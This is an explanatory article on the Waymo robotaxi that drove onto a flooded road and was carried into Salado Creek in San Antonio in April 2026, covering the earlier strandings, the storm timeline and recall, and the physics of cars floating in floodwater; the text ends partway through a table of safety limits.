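# The Waymo robotaxi swept away by floodwater in San Antonio, April 2026

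## Waymo in San Antonio before the flood

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, which are taxis without a human driver. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. On the night of 20 April 2026, in heavy rain, one of its cars drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the water carried it into Salado Creek. Nobody was in the car, and nobody was hurt. Waymo later recalled nearly 3,800 robotaxis over the fault, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The San Antonio service was less than eight weeks old when the car was swept away, and another of its cars had been caught in high water about two weeks earlier.

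### The car and its sensors

Waymo's San Antonio cars are Jaguar I-PACEs, electric SUVs that the company fits with sensors and a computer. The added hardware and software form an automated driving system (ADS), which does all of the driving with no human at the wheel. Waymo's ADS, called the Waymo Driver, relies on three main kinds of sensor.

Cameras capture colour and lettering, so the software can distinguish a red traffic light from a green one or read a sign, but a single image doesn't directly measure distance. Lidar, short for "light detection and ranging", measures distance by emitting laser pulses that bounce off objects and return to the vehicle, as San Antonio Current explained when Waymo was preparing to open in the city. The delay of each pulse gives the distance to the object that reflected it. Light reflected by a wall 30 metres away returns in about 200 billionths of a second.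 Measurements taken in every direction form a three-dimensional model of the surroundings. The most visible lidar unit is in the spinning dome on the roof. Radar works on the same principle with radio waves. It produces a coarser picture, but rain and darkness interfere with it less, and the change in the echo's frequency also gives the speed at which an object is approaching or moving away.

The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026), a page of advice for other road users, lists what the three sensors detect: pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. The list does not include water, but the page was not meant as a technical specification, so the omission is weak evidence about what the sensors could detect.

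The car also carries a map. Chris Bonelli, a product communications manager at Waymo, said on launch day that the company makes a detailed 3D map before opening in a city, according to local television station KSAT's report *Waymo’s driverless cars begin limited service in San Antonio for invited riders* (2026). He said the map includes information such as which lanes are for turning only, where the complicated intersections are and where the speed limit changes. These are all fixed features of the road. Information about whether a street is flooded on a particular evening has to come from the car's sensors or from someone who sends it to the car.

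### Operating scope and remote assistance

Waymo lets its cars drive themselves only in certain places and weather and on certain types of road. These limits make up the cars' operating scope, which engineers often call the "operational design domain". In San Antonio, the scope at launch covered surface streets inside a fixed zone but not highways or interstates. Waymo advertised rides there 24 hours a day, seven days a week, on its *Service areas* help page.

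Weather is the least definite part of the scope. In its launch announcement, *Ready to Ride*, Waymo wrote that its technology could handle conditions "from the bright midday sun to sudden downpours to freezing temperatures." This was a promotional line about four cities, and the announcement did not mention flooding. Driving through a downpour mostly means coping with wet roads and poor visibility, while the right response to a flooded road may be not to drive on it at all.

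A company can also narrow the scope at short notice by pausing service. Staff take the cars off the road based on the forecast or conditions on the streets, so a pause does not depend on any one car's software recognising a hazard.

Waymo's remote assistance staff answer queries from cars that run into difficulty during a drive. Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program such cars to stop and request this help when the software cannot work out what to do. In March 2026, City of San Antonio officials similarly told residents that a car may stop if its sensors detect something odd, and that drivers behind it may have to go around.

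Koopman was commenting on a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 that left tens of thousands of people without electricity. Some Waymo cars halted in traffic and added to the gridlock. He blamed "operational management" rather than the software in the cars. In his view, the company could not deal with so many cars needing assistance at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. His criticism points to one limit of remote assistance, which is the number of staff available. Another limit, which the San Francisco cars did not run into, is that staff can only answer a request that the car sends. Remote assistance therefore offers little protection if the software classes a hazard as something the car can drive through.

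### The service that opened in February 2026

Waymo began mapping San Antonio's streets in May 2025, according to San Antonio Current. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo officially launches self-driving robotaxis in San Antonio* reports that the company usually tests routes with human drivers first. Waymo then opened rides to employees in the autumn of 2025 and to the public on 24 February 2026.

Waymo opened to the public in San Antonio, Dallas, Houston and Orlando on the same day. It had never launched in several cities at once, and the four brought its commercial metropolitan areas to ten. The company planned to serve more than 20 cities and expected to reach a million rides a week by the end of the year. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) reported initial zones of 25 to 60 square miles in the Texas cities, with no safety driver in the cars.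 San Antonio's zone was at the top of that range.

Waymo's San Antonio service zone covered 60 square miles (about 155 square kilometres). *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*, a San Antonio Express-News article republished by Government Technology, places it roughly between Interstate 10, to the south and west, and the ring road Loop 410, to the north and east. The zone stretched from North Star Mall in the north to the fairgrounds and the Frost Bank Center arena. It included downtown, the River Walk, the Alamo, the convention centre and neighbourhoods such as Pearl, Southtown, Alamo Heights and Government Hill.

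The number of cars in this area is known only roughly. Bonelli told Axios that the initial fleet consisted of "dozens" of I-PACEs and would grow to "hundreds" (*Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio*, 2026). He declined to say how many people were in the first group of riders. Waymo chose them from people who had downloaded its app, added more in stages, and planned to open the service to the public later in the year. Robotaxis also drive empty between rides, so an unoccupied Waymo was an ordinary sight on San Antonio streets.

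On 31 March, 20 days before the flood, Waymo added trips to and from San Antonio International Airport, with drop-offs at the terminal kerb and pickups in the rideshare areas. A company spokesperson said in KSAT's *Waymo expands service in Alamo City with San Antonio International Airport transportation* (2026) that no other fully autonomous ride service had offered airport transport in Texas.

In the first two months, several videos on social media showed Waymo cars driving against traffic, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety defects, was also scrutinizing the company because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin and one had struck a child, who walked away, near a school in California.

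In its launch announcement, Waymo reported a tenfold reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse, compared with human drivers, over 127 million miles, and a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. These are Waymo's own figures, and because they count crashes, they may not include a car that stalls in deep water without hitting anything. Axios noted at the launch that San Antonio had no public dashboard of incidents involving driverless cars, and that the nearest substitute was a state crash database. That database may not include such a stall either.

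### Why San Antonio floods quickly

South Central Texas is among the most flood-prone regions in the United States. Floods in San Antonio often rise quickly because rain that falls on roofs, car parks and roads cannot soak in and runs straight into drainage channels and creeks. In many places, those creeks run across the streets.

At a low-water crossing, the road dips to the level of the stream bed instead of passing over it on a bridge. The bed is dry or nearly dry for most of the year, and traffic crosses normally. When the stream rises, it flows over the road. The Watchers (2026), a website that tracks natural hazards, reported that runoff built up rapidly across urban roads during a storm on 1 May 2026, with flooding concentrated at low-water crossings and along drainage channels. Fast water moved down San Pedro Creek and similar channels. The city had more than 30 road closures that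 day.

In May 2026, the city published a list of the ten crossings where the San Antonio Fire Department had made the most high-water rescues from 2015 through 2025. The figures below come from the City of San Antonio's *Flood Awareness Week* (2026).

| Location | Rescues, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|
| Old Seguin Road at Salado Creek | 46 |
| Old O'Connor Road, north of Lookout Road | 31 |
| Hollyhock Road, west of Babcock Road | 20 |
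| Pinn Road, south of West Commerce Street | 14 |
| Spencer Lane, east of Balcones | 13 |
| Ira Lee Road, north of Austin Highway | 12 |
| Sleepy Hollow at Sunburst | 10 |
| Gibbs Sprawl Road at Rosillo Creek | 10 |
| West Commerce Street, from Pinn Road to Military | 9 |
| North Loop Road, southeast of West North Loop | 8 |

The list totals 173 rescues at ten places in eleven years. More than a quarter were at Old Seguin Road, where the fire department made about four rescues a year and where the creek later swept away the Waymo car. The ten places are drawn from across the city, not only the area Waymo served, and the list leaves out rescues made anywhere else. A single storm can require many rescues. The City of San Antonio's *San Antonio Responds to Widespread Flooding and Ongoing Recovery* reports more than 70 water rescues during one deadly flood.

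According to the city's notice, many of the ten crossings were only inches deep at the beginning of a storm. A driver who arrives a little later finds a current, but the crossing looks much the same from behind the wheel. Human drivers often misjudge this, which helps explain how people end up needing rescue. The National Weather Service attributes more than half of all flood deaths in the country to vehicles driven into flooded roads. The city advises drivers to turn around at any flooded road or barricade and find another route, and it posts barricaded crossings online in real time.

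Waymo's cars got little practice with heavy rain or flooding in their first weeks in the city because the winter had been dry. According to rainfall totals in Morris (2026), in *Monthly Hydrologic and Flood Stage Report*, San Antonio received 1.90 inches of rain from January through March, less than a third of the normal 6.01. April then brought 7.46 inches, three times its average. Much of the month's runoff soaked into what Morris, writing for the National Weather Service, called "moisture starved ground", and the region's reservoirs stayed low. Parts of the city still flooded, since dry soil does not drain paved intersections.

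### Phoenix, September 2025

Waymo's cars had got stuck in floodwater before the company opened in San Antonio. On a Friday in September 2025, a storm brought heavy rain to Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo already offered public rides. Viewers filmed its cars, some with people inside, stuck in several flooded places in Phoenix and neighbouring Scottsdale, according to ABC15's *Waymo temporarily suspends operations amid severe flash flooding in Metro Phoenix*. In Scottsdale, probably during the same storm, one Waymo drove onto a flooded road with strong currents and its passengers were trapped until rescuers arrived, according to the Copper Courier's *Waymo drives into flash flood, trapping passengers inside* (2025), published on 3 October.

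Nobody was hurt in Phoenix, and crews towed the cars to safety. None of these outlets reported how deep the water was, so it is unclear whether the cars entered shallow water that then rose or drove straight into deep water. The first would mean the software failed to anticipate the rising water, while the second would mean it failed to recognise, or act on, a danger already in front of the car.

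Waymo responded by suspending service across the whole metropolitan area for three days. When it announced the pause, its teams were already removing cars from the roads, so the water had caught some of them before the announcement. Asked what a stranded passenger should do, a representative told ABC15 that riders could reach support staff at any hour through the car or the app, that those staff could call emergency services, and that Phoenix first responders had been trained to operate the cars manually. These measures help once a car is stuck, but they don't prevent other cars from driving into the water.

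The reports do not show whether Waymo changed anything in the cars afterwards. Those from Arizona date from the storm or soon after it, too early to record a software change, and the Express-News, looking back in April 2026, mentioned only the pause. There is some evidence, though, that Waymo's practice changed. *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas Due to Flash Flood* (Small, 2025) reported that on Christmas Day 2025, two months before it opened in San Antonio, Waymo stopped its service throughout San Francisco and told customers in the app that the reason was a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service. This time the stated trigger was an official warning rather than a string of stranded cars. The shutdown came five days after the power cut that had drawn Koopman's complaint about suspending too late, so Waymo may have been responding to that as much as to Phoenix.

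### The car at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive

Waymo's first trouble with floodwater in San Antonio came in early April 2026, when a car became stranded near the corner of McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive. Clayton (2026), in *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service*, an article for Texas Public Radio, wrote that this happened about two weeks before 20 April, that the car was unoccupied and that no one was injured. The Express-News gave the same location and timing. Neither outlet reported how deep the water was, how long the car stood in it, or who got it out.

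Two weeks before 20 April would be about the 6th, but the weather record does not settle the date. Morris's summary of April for the National Weather Service describes rain on the 11th and 12th, the 20th and 21st, and the 30th, but none in the first ten days. The storms of the 11th and 12th dropped their heaviest rain on the southern Edwards Plateau, west of the city, and on the coastal plains. Perhaps the most likely explanation is a short local downpour, which can flood one intersection and still be left out of a regional summary. "About two weeks" may also have been a loose estimate, and the car may have got stuck nearer to the 12th.

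McCullough and Contour is not among the city's ten most dangerous crossings, so a rule keeping the cars away from those ten in wet weather would not have prevented this stranding.

The earlier stranding seems to have attracted little notice at the time. When KSAT reported the loss of the second car on 21 April and reviewed the service's troubles since February, it mentioned the wrong-way videos but not the earlier flood. The Express-News article a week later included the stranding as background.

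There is no sign that Waymo changed anything between the two events. Its cars were still driving in San Antonio on 20 April, and both Clayton and the Express-News report that the suspension of service began after that night's loss. The Express-News also listed the company's earlier halts (during the Phoenix floods, protests in Los Angeles and the San Francisco power cut) and did not include one in San Antonio in early April. The reporters could have missed a stop of a few hours. Clayton called the pause after 20 April the company's longest in San Antonio "to date", which leaves room for shorter ones. The software recall that Waymo filed in May arose from the loss of the car on 20 April, not from the incident at McCullough Avenue.

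After losing the second car, Waymo told the Express-News that it was reviewing its San Antonio operations to "refine our flood monitoring mitigations". The word "refine" suggests that it already had some form of flood monitoring in early April. Waymo did not explain what that monitoring consisted of, or whether the first stranded car led anyone there to re-examine it.

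## The storm and the loss of the car on 20 April 2026

On Monday 20 April 2026, showers and thunderstorms stalled for several hours over the Interstate 35 corridor running northeast from San Antonio. The heaviest rain, 5 to 6 inches, fell in a narrow band from the northeast of the city to McQueeney, a community farther east, according to Morris.

### Rainfall and flood warnings

San Antonio International Airport, where Waymo had begun picking up passengers three weeks earlier, recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain on Monday, 20 April, according to a KSAT figure relayed by WMMO (2026), a Florida radio station. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that it was the airport's third-wettest April day on record. Harrison Tran, a National Weather Service meteorologist, told the San Antonio Report that the airport typically gets about 2.42 inches in all of April.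 Monday's rain was also more than double the city's total from January through March.

Rainfall totals for the wider area vary. While the rain was still falling, KSAT (2026) gave 3 to 6 inches for some places and singled out the Northeast Side. The San Antonio Report later gave 4 to 7 inches for parts of northern Bexar County, which contains the city. Those ranges are compatible, but FOX Weather's *Flooding turns deadly as Texas reels from significant rainfall* (2026) reported over 9 inches just north of San Antonio. Morris, writing more than three weeks after the storm, reported nothing that high, so the figure may come from a single unchecked gauge.

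The National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning* (2026), its first bulletin of the day for San Antonio, went out at 1:50 p.m. Such a warning means that fast-rising water is already flooding an area or is about to. This one covered northeastern Bexar County and parts of two neighbouring counties, and the places it listed included the airport and Alamo Heights, both of which Waymo served. Forecasters asked for particular caution during the afternoon and evening commute and rated the damage threat "considerable", the middle of three levels. An hour later, the agency's *Flash Flood Statement* (2026) added a report of a swift-water rescue in the northeast of the county.

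| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mon. 1:50 p.m. | First warning, until 5 p.m.; 1 to 3 inches of rain so far | National Weather Service |
| 2:10 p.m. | Swift-water rescue reported at Nacogdoches and Cattleman Street | National Weather Service |
| 3:22 p.m. | Warning extended to 6 p.m.; flash flooding "already occurring" | National Weather Service |
| 5:15 p.m. | 2 to 4 inches in three hours around the airport and to its northeast | National Weather Service |
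| 5:57 p.m. | Second warning, until 9 p.m.; webcams and reports confirm flooding | National Weather Service |
| 8:02 p.m. | New storms in the west of the county move towards areas already soaked | National Weather Service |
| Tue. 4:00 a.m. | Salado Creek reaches flood stage at Loop 13 | Morris |
| 6:15 a.m. | The creek crests there at 19.27 feet | Morris |
| 9:30 a.m. | The creek drops below flood stage there | Morris |

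In the 5:57 p.m. warning, forecasters told drivers to be especially careful at night, when flood dangers are harder to recognise. It is unclear whether a warning remained in force after 9 p.m. The local National Weather Service office numbers its flash flood warnings in sequence, and it issued the next one at 7:06 on Tuesday morning, for Williamson County, north of Austin. San Antonio therefore got no new warning overnight. However, an extension keeps the original number, so forecasters may have extended the second warning past 9 p.m.

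Ten months earlier, in June 2025, floodwater swept vehicles off an access road beside Loop 410, near Perrin Beitel in northeast San Antonio, and killed 13 people in a single morning. On 20 April, many residents received emergency alerts on their phones. Organisers cancelled the Texas Cavaliers River Parade, one of the main events of the city's annual Fiesta, because of the flash flood warning and the evening forecast.

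### High water across the city

The San Antonio Fire Department handled 24 calls about high water between 11 a.m. on Monday and Tuesday morning, its spokesman Joseph Arrington told the San Antonio Report. FOX 4's *1 dead as San Antonio flooding prompts dozens of high water calls* cites the same spokesman for a figure of 26, perhaps a later count. The calls came from all over the city, mostly from drivers whose cars had stalled in the water, so many people misjudged flooded roads in the same storm.

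Arrington said only one call required a full rescue. Overnight, a crew used a ladder truck to take two people off a vehicle near Pinn Road, which is also on the city's list of its ten worst crossings. Arrington's count seems to conflict with the weather service's report of a swift-water rescue at 2:10 p.m. Another department may have handled that call, or it may have involved a stalled car whose driver needed little help. In Cibolo, a suburb to the northeast, firefighters rescued three students from rising water.

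One person died in the flooding. At about 6:44 a.m. on Tuesday, police went to J Street Park, on the East Side, after reports of a man calling for help. They found him holding on to a tree limb in Salado Creek and asked for a water rescue, but they stopped hearing him before the crew arrived. Firefighters later recovered his body. No account connects his death with the Waymo car, which had gone into the same creek the day before.

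The best continuous measurement of Salado Creek comes from a gauge at Loop 13, in the south of the city. *Salado Creek at Loop 13* (2025), the gauge's page, lists flood stage as 18 feet, moderate flooding as 20 and major flooding as 22. The gauge read about 4.9 feet in dry weather in December 2025. Tuesday's crest of 19.27 feet was more than 14 feet above that, but still only a minor flood.

These readings are a poor guide to the floodwater that swept the car away. A gauge measures height above a fixed reference point, not depth on a nearby road. Loop 13 is also downstream of the area with the heaviest rain, so the high water took hours to reach it. On Monday evening the creek there was still below flood stage, although streets in the northeast had been flooding since the afternoon.

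### What is known about the car

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), in which Waymo described the defect to the regulator, gives the most detailed account of what the car did, in two sentences. Waymo wrote that the unoccupied car came to "an untraversable flooded section of a roadway" with a 40 mph speed limit, detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. Waymo did not give the car's speed before or after it slowed down.

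In its account to NHTSA, Waymo did not mention that the water carried the car away. In an emailed statement to the Express-News, which Government Technology carried, the company wrote that the car "entered a flooded roadway and was pulled into an active waterway". A company spokesman also said the car was "caught in the rising waters".

The spokesman's phrase suggests that the flood rose around the car, whereas Waymo told NHTSA in its filing that the car detected the water and then drove into it. Both could be true if the water was still rising when the car entered it. The filing is more reliable on the order of events because it is a formal submission to a regulator and contains an admission against the company's interest.

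Waymo's statement did not name the waterway, but Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) and Pope and Salazar's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (2026) both identify it as Salado Creek. A city spokesman also told the Express-News that park police had let Waymo onto the trail along Salado Creek, near Pletz Park, to retrieve the car.

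The evidence that the car was empty comes mainly from Waymo, which called it unoccupied in its first statements and again in the filing. Waymo spokesman Bonelli told Sundeen of the San Antonio Report that there were no passengers and no injuries. Later national coverage, such as ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, relies on the filing and on unnamed sources, so it adds little independent confirmation.

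There is no real reason to doubt Waymo's account that the car was empty, which is consistent with the fire department's. The department's only full rescue was near Pinn Road, on the other side of the city, and officials reported no injuries apart from the death at J Street Park. A passenger in a car floating down a creek would very probably have called for help or been reported missing.

### The day and the hour

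Early reports gave different dates for the loss of the car. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters* (2026), published at 6:21 p.m. on Tuesday 21 April, puts it on that Tuesday and cites Waymo as its source. Waymo's filing gives Monday 20 April, and the Express-News and WMMO also say Monday. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1544* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives 20 April too, but its editors relied partly on the filing. Monday is almost certainly right, and FOX 7 Austin probably used the day it heard the news.

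Nobody has published the hour of the loss. The Express-News wrote that the water overtook the car on "the night of April 20", and the sun set at about 8 p.m. Waymo told NHTSA that after the loss, on the same date, it restricted where and when its cars could drive. Taken literally, these two statements put the loss between about 8 p.m. and midnight. The window is approximate, because a reporter may call 7 p.m. "night" and Waymo may have dated the restrictions in California time, two hours behind Texas.

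The car was probably still driving several hours after the first flash flood warning. Warnings had covered part of Waymo's San Antonio service area since 1:50 p.m., and by 5:57 p.m. forecasters had webcam evidence of flooding. Waymo had stopped its whole San Francisco service on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning, but it has not explained why it did not take every car off the road in San Antonio.

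Waymo probably stopped carrying passengers after the car was lost, as WMMO and the Express-News report. The San Antonio Report mentions both events without giving their order, so the pause may have come first. Even if it did, it would not have cleared the streets at once, since each car still had to drive somewhere to park.

### Where the car entered the water

On 21 April, WMMO reported that Waymo had not said where it lost the car, and Waymo did not name the road in its filing two weeks later. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), does not give a location either. Sundeen wrote that the car entered a flooded lane "near Salado Creek".

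The car was retrieved near Pletz Park, though the creek may have carried it some distance. Old Seguin Road, the Salado Creek crossing at the top of the city's rescue list, is an obvious candidate for where it entered the water, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has confirmed this.

The type of road is uncertain too. One news report called the place a low-water crossing, while Waymo referred only to a "flooded roadway". A low-water crossing would fit what happened, because the current there can push a car off the downstream side. But a road alongside the creek could also flood when the creek overflows, and the 40 mph speed limit isn't enough to tell which type of road it was.

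NHTSA's letter describes the defect as a tendency to slow and then drive into "standing water". The phrase summarises the defect across the whole fleet, so it is weak evidence about this road. Standing water can stall or float a car, but it takes a current to pull one into a creek. The water there must therefore have been moving by the time it carried the car off, although it may have looked still from a distance.

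### What has not been disclosed

The depth of the water and the speed of the current are not public, so it is unclear whether the car drove straight into deep water or into shallow water that then rose. The same is unclear for the cars stranded in Phoenix.

None of the accounts of the loss mentions a barricade, a road closure or flashing warning lights at the scene. If the city had barricaded the road, Waymo could in principle have learned of the closure from the city's online list before the car reached the water. The barricade would also have been a solid object for the car's sensors to detect.

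Waymo has not explained why the car was driving empty. It may have been on its way to pick up a rider, looking for somewhere to wait, or returning to a depot. If Waymo was already taking its cars off the roads because of the storm, this one may have been on its way in.

Waymo did not tell NHTSA whether the car asked remote assistance staff for help, whether anyone answered, or whether anyone was watching as it approached the water. If the car asked and no one answered, that would suggest a staffing problem like the one Koopman saw in San Francisco. If a staff member had approved the route, the error would be partly human. The filing describes the car detecting the water and proceeding but does not mention a person, which makes it somewhat more likely that the software acted alone.

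A federal crash report could answer some of these questions. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and the agency publishes the data. Waymo has reported water damage this way before. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), a copy of one such entry on a robotaxi-tracking site, describes a driverless Waymo that went through standing water in Austin at 12:37 a.m. one night in October 2025. The recorded speed was 20 mph, and the car was damaged. Waymo wrote that it reported the case because a vehicle had to be towed, and it marked the conditions as within the car's operating scope.

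A comparable entry for San Antonio would probably give the hour, the car's speed and whether the automated system was engaged. It would not give the day or the street, because the public versions redact both. An unrelated San Antonio entry from April 2026, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), has the same redactions. It describes a car that rolled into the back of a Waymo at a red light. The news coverage of the flood cites no crash report for the lost car.

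Police records might identify the road. The Express-News asked the San Antonio Police Department for its records of the incident but was still waiting for them on 28 April. Sundeen's coverage of the recall in May relied on Waymo's filing and its spokesman, not police documents. Video would be better evidence. The car's cameras presumably recorded its approach to the water, but Waymo has not mentioned any such recording in its statements or its filing.

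## How moving water carries a car away

We can estimate how much water it takes to move a Jaguar I-PACE even without the depth and current on 20 April, because only a few forces are involved and laboratories have measured them on other cars. The calculations here are illustrations with assumed values and do not describe what happened that night.

### Weight, grip and current

Water pushes up on a car with a force, called buoyancy, equal to the weight of the water the car displaces. This force is small while only the wheels are wet and grows quickly once the water rises above the floor, because the cabin is mostly air.

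Tyres grip in proportion to the weight pressing them onto the road, so when buoyancy supports half a car's weight, the car loses about half its grip. Braking, steering and acceleration all depend on grip, so neither a human driver nor an ADS can do much once it has gone.

The current pushes the car sideways. Drivers usually meet a flood where a stream crosses the road, so the water hits the long side of the car. The push grows with the square of the current's speed, so water moving twice as fast pushes four times as hard. The car slides when the push exceeds the tires' remaining grip. If the water is deep enough to carry the car's whole weight, the car floats and even a weak current will move it.

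A car that has started to slide tends to keep sliding, because a slipping tyre grips less than a stationary one. *Vehicle Stability Testing for Flood Flows* (Smith, Modra and colleagues, 2017), a University of New South Wales study, reports that in videos of real floods, the rear wheels usually lift first, because the engine's weight holds the front down, and the car swings round on its front wheels. It then often drifts off the road into deeper, faster water.

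An I-PACE would probably rise more evenly than a front-heavy car. It has no engine, and its battery lies low between the axles, which gives it a 50:50 weight distribution, according to Jaguar Land Rover's *Jaguar Charges Ahead With All-New Electric I-PACE* (2018).

### The depth at which an I-PACE floats

A car floats when the water it displaces weighs as much as the car does. For a simplified car with a flat floor, that happens at the depth

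h = c + m / (ρAk)

where h is the water depth, c the ground clearance, m the car's mass and ρ the density of water (1,000 kg per cubic metre). A is the car's footprint, its length times its width, and k is the share of that footprint that displaces water. A car is not a box: it has wheel arches and rounded ends, and water fills gaps in the underbody, so k is less than 1.

Jaguar gives the I-PACE's length as 4.682 metres and its unladen weight as 2,208 kg. The US version weighs 4,784 pounds, or about 2,170 kg, according to Kelley Blue Book's *2024 Jaguar I-PACE Specs, Features & Options*. CarExpert, a car-review site, lists a width of 1.895 metres, which makes the footprint about 8.9 square metres. With a mass of 2,200 kg, an assumed clearance of 0.15 metres and an assumed k of 0.8, the sum is

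h = 0.15 + 2,200 / (1,000 × 8.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.46 metres

or about 18 inches.

Published figures for the car's ground clearance differ. 91Wheels' *What is the ground clearance of Jaguar I-Pace?* gives both 142 and 174 mm, while CarExpert gives 185 mm for an unladen car. The highest figure would raise the floating depth to 0.49 metres. Waymo's sensors and computer add weight, but every extra 100 kg raises the depth by only 1.4 cm. Four passengers of 60 kg each would add about 3 cm, so an unoccupied car floats in slightly shallower water than a full one. The value of k is a bigger uncertainty, since lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the floating depth to 0.56 metres.

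### How a current lowers that depth

A car can slide well before it floats. It does so when

½ρC·S·v² > μ(W − B)

The left side is the drag, or the push of the current. C is the drag coefficient, which depends mainly on the car's shape and the flow around it. S is the area of the car's side below the waterline, and v is the speed of the current. On the right, W is the car's weight, B is the buoyancy, and μ is the friction coefficient, the ratio of the tyres' grip to the weight on them. W and B are forces, so the mass of the car and the mass of the displaced water are each multiplied by gravitational acceleration, 9.81 metres per second squared.

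An I-PACE standing side-on to the current in 0.30 metres of water, about a foot, has the lowest 0.15 metres of its body submerged. That part displaces about 1,070 kg of water, which takes nearly half the car's weight off the tyres. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.3, the tyres can then resist about 3,300 newtons of sideways force. With a drag coefficient C of 2.0, a current of 1 metre per second pushes with 700 newtons, and a current of 2 metres per second pushes with 2,800. The car slides at about 2.2 metres per second.

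Both coefficients are cautious choices. Smith and colleagues measured drag coefficients of roughly 1.0 to 1.8 on a 1:18 model of a Toyota Yaris and adopted 2.0. They measured a μ of 0.75 to 0.78 for a real car on their laboratory's concrete floor, but a flooded road may be covered in mud and gravel. The μ of 0.3 dates from 1967. *Appropriate Safety Criteria for Vehicles* (Shand, Cox and colleagues, 2011) traces how two Australian engineers reached it. They started from 0.5 for a worn tyre braking on a smooth causeway, then made deductions for sideways force, slipping and floating debris.

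The table gives the depth at which the same I-PACE would start to slide, first with those cautious values and then with a firmer grip (μ of 0.75, C of 1.5). It leaves out drag on the wheels, which would lower the depths a little.

| Speed of current | Sliding depth, poor grip | Sliding depth, good grip |
|---|---|---|
| Still water (the car floats) | 0.46 m (18 in) | 0.46 m (18 in) |
| 1 m/s (2.2 mph) | 0.40 m (16 in) | 0.44 m (17 in) |
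| 2 m/s (4.5 mph) | 0.31 m (12 in) | 0.39 m (16 in) |
| 3 m/s (6.7 mph) | 0.25 m (10 in) | 0.34 m (14 in) |
| 4 m/s (8.9 mph) | 0.22 m (9 in) | 0.30 m (12 in) |

Currents of 3 to 4 metres per second are realistic where a flood pours over a causeway or bridge, according to Smith and colleagues. On a slippery road, a current of 4 metres per second would halve the depth needed to move the car.

### Tests on models and real cars

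For decades the evidence came from tests of small model cars in flumes, laboratory channels with flowing water. In 1967 a 1:25 scale model of a Ford Falcon floated at a depth equivalent to 0.57 metres for the full-size car. From tests of a model Morris Mini published in 1973, Shand and colleagues inferred that the car's rear would float at 0.42 metres and its front at 0.5. They warned that modern cars may be less stable than those results suggest, because the cars tend to have lower floors and better seals.

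Smith and colleagues then put two real cars, a Yaris weighing 1,045 kg and a Nissan Patrol, a large four-wheel drive weighing 2,478 kg, in tanks of still water and dragged them sideways with a winch. Moving the Yaris by both axles took about 10,000 newtons on the bare floor, about 7,500 newtons in 0.30 metres of water, and 2,000 newtons in 0.50 metres. At 0.56 metres, its rear wheels were off the floor, though its front wheels still touched, and a person could push the car by hand.

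The Patrol's rear wheels lost all grip in water about 0.95 metres deep. The Patrol weighs only a little more than an I-PACE, but its floor is 0.50 metres above the ground, so it is a poor guide to how the I-PACE would behave. Smith and colleagues cautioned that lighter, lower SUVs would be substantially more vulnerable.

These results suggest that 0.46 metres is on the low side for an I-PACE. With k at 0.8, the same formula predicts that the Yaris with a 60 kg driver would float at about 0.35 metres, far below the measured depth. The formula ignores the suspension, which extends as the water lifts the body and keeps the wheels on the ground for longer. Some water also leaked in, and an engine bay that is open underneath displaces little. The formula matches the measurements with k at about 0.35 for the Yaris and 0.6 for the Patrol. The I-PACE has a broad battery under its cabin and no engine,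 so its k is probably higher than the Yaris's, but nobody seems to have published a test of one.

In the study *Full Scale Experimental Investigations*, a real passenger car floated in 0.40 metres of water, under about 11,000 newtons of buoyancy. That force implies a car of about 1.1 tonnes, close to the weight of the Yaris with its driver, yet it floated in water more than 15 cm shallower. Body shape and sealing evidently matter as much as weight.

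Most of the experiments used stationary cars, whereas the Waymo car drove into the water. Smith and colleagues thought that a car rolling into a flood might gain some lift and lose more grip. Smith and colleagues also treated a side-on current as generally the worst case, but in a German flume study a model car was least stable when the current hit it at 45 degrees.

### Sealed and leaking cars

*Safety criteria for the trafficability of inundated roads in urban floodings* (Kramer, Terheiden and Wieprecht, 2016) also offers the clearest comparison of a sealed car with a leaking one. A watertight model of a Volkswagen Golf, about a tenth of full size, floated at a full-scale equivalent depth of 0.45 metres. The researchers then put a real Golf of the same shape in a steel tank and let the water rise around it. In 11 runs it floated at depths between 0.57 and 0.63 metres, even though draining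 its fluids had made it slightly lighter than the car the model represented.

The likely reason is that water inside a car cancels buoyancy. A sealed cabin displaces water with air, but once it fills to the level outside, it displaces little more than the volume of its metal, glass and seats. About 1,000 litres would have to leak into the I-PACE in the example above before it could stay on the ground in 0.60 metres of water.

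Water takes time to leak into a car. In one of the Golf runs, the level inside lagged a few minutes behind the level outside, and the car floated sooner when Kramer and colleagues filled the tank faster. Real urban floods rise faster than their tank did, and a car that drives into deep water meets the full depth within seconds. They therefore considered the sealed model the more sensible basis for safety limits. A leaking car may later settle back onto its wheels, but by then the current may have moved it off the road.

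### Safety limits and official warnings

Australian engineers have used such tests to derive design limits for flooded roads. Shand and colleagues proposed three vehicle classes, each with a maximum depth in still water and a maximum value for depth (in metres) multiplied by current speed (in metres per second).

| Class | Still-water depth | Depth × speed |
|---|---|---|
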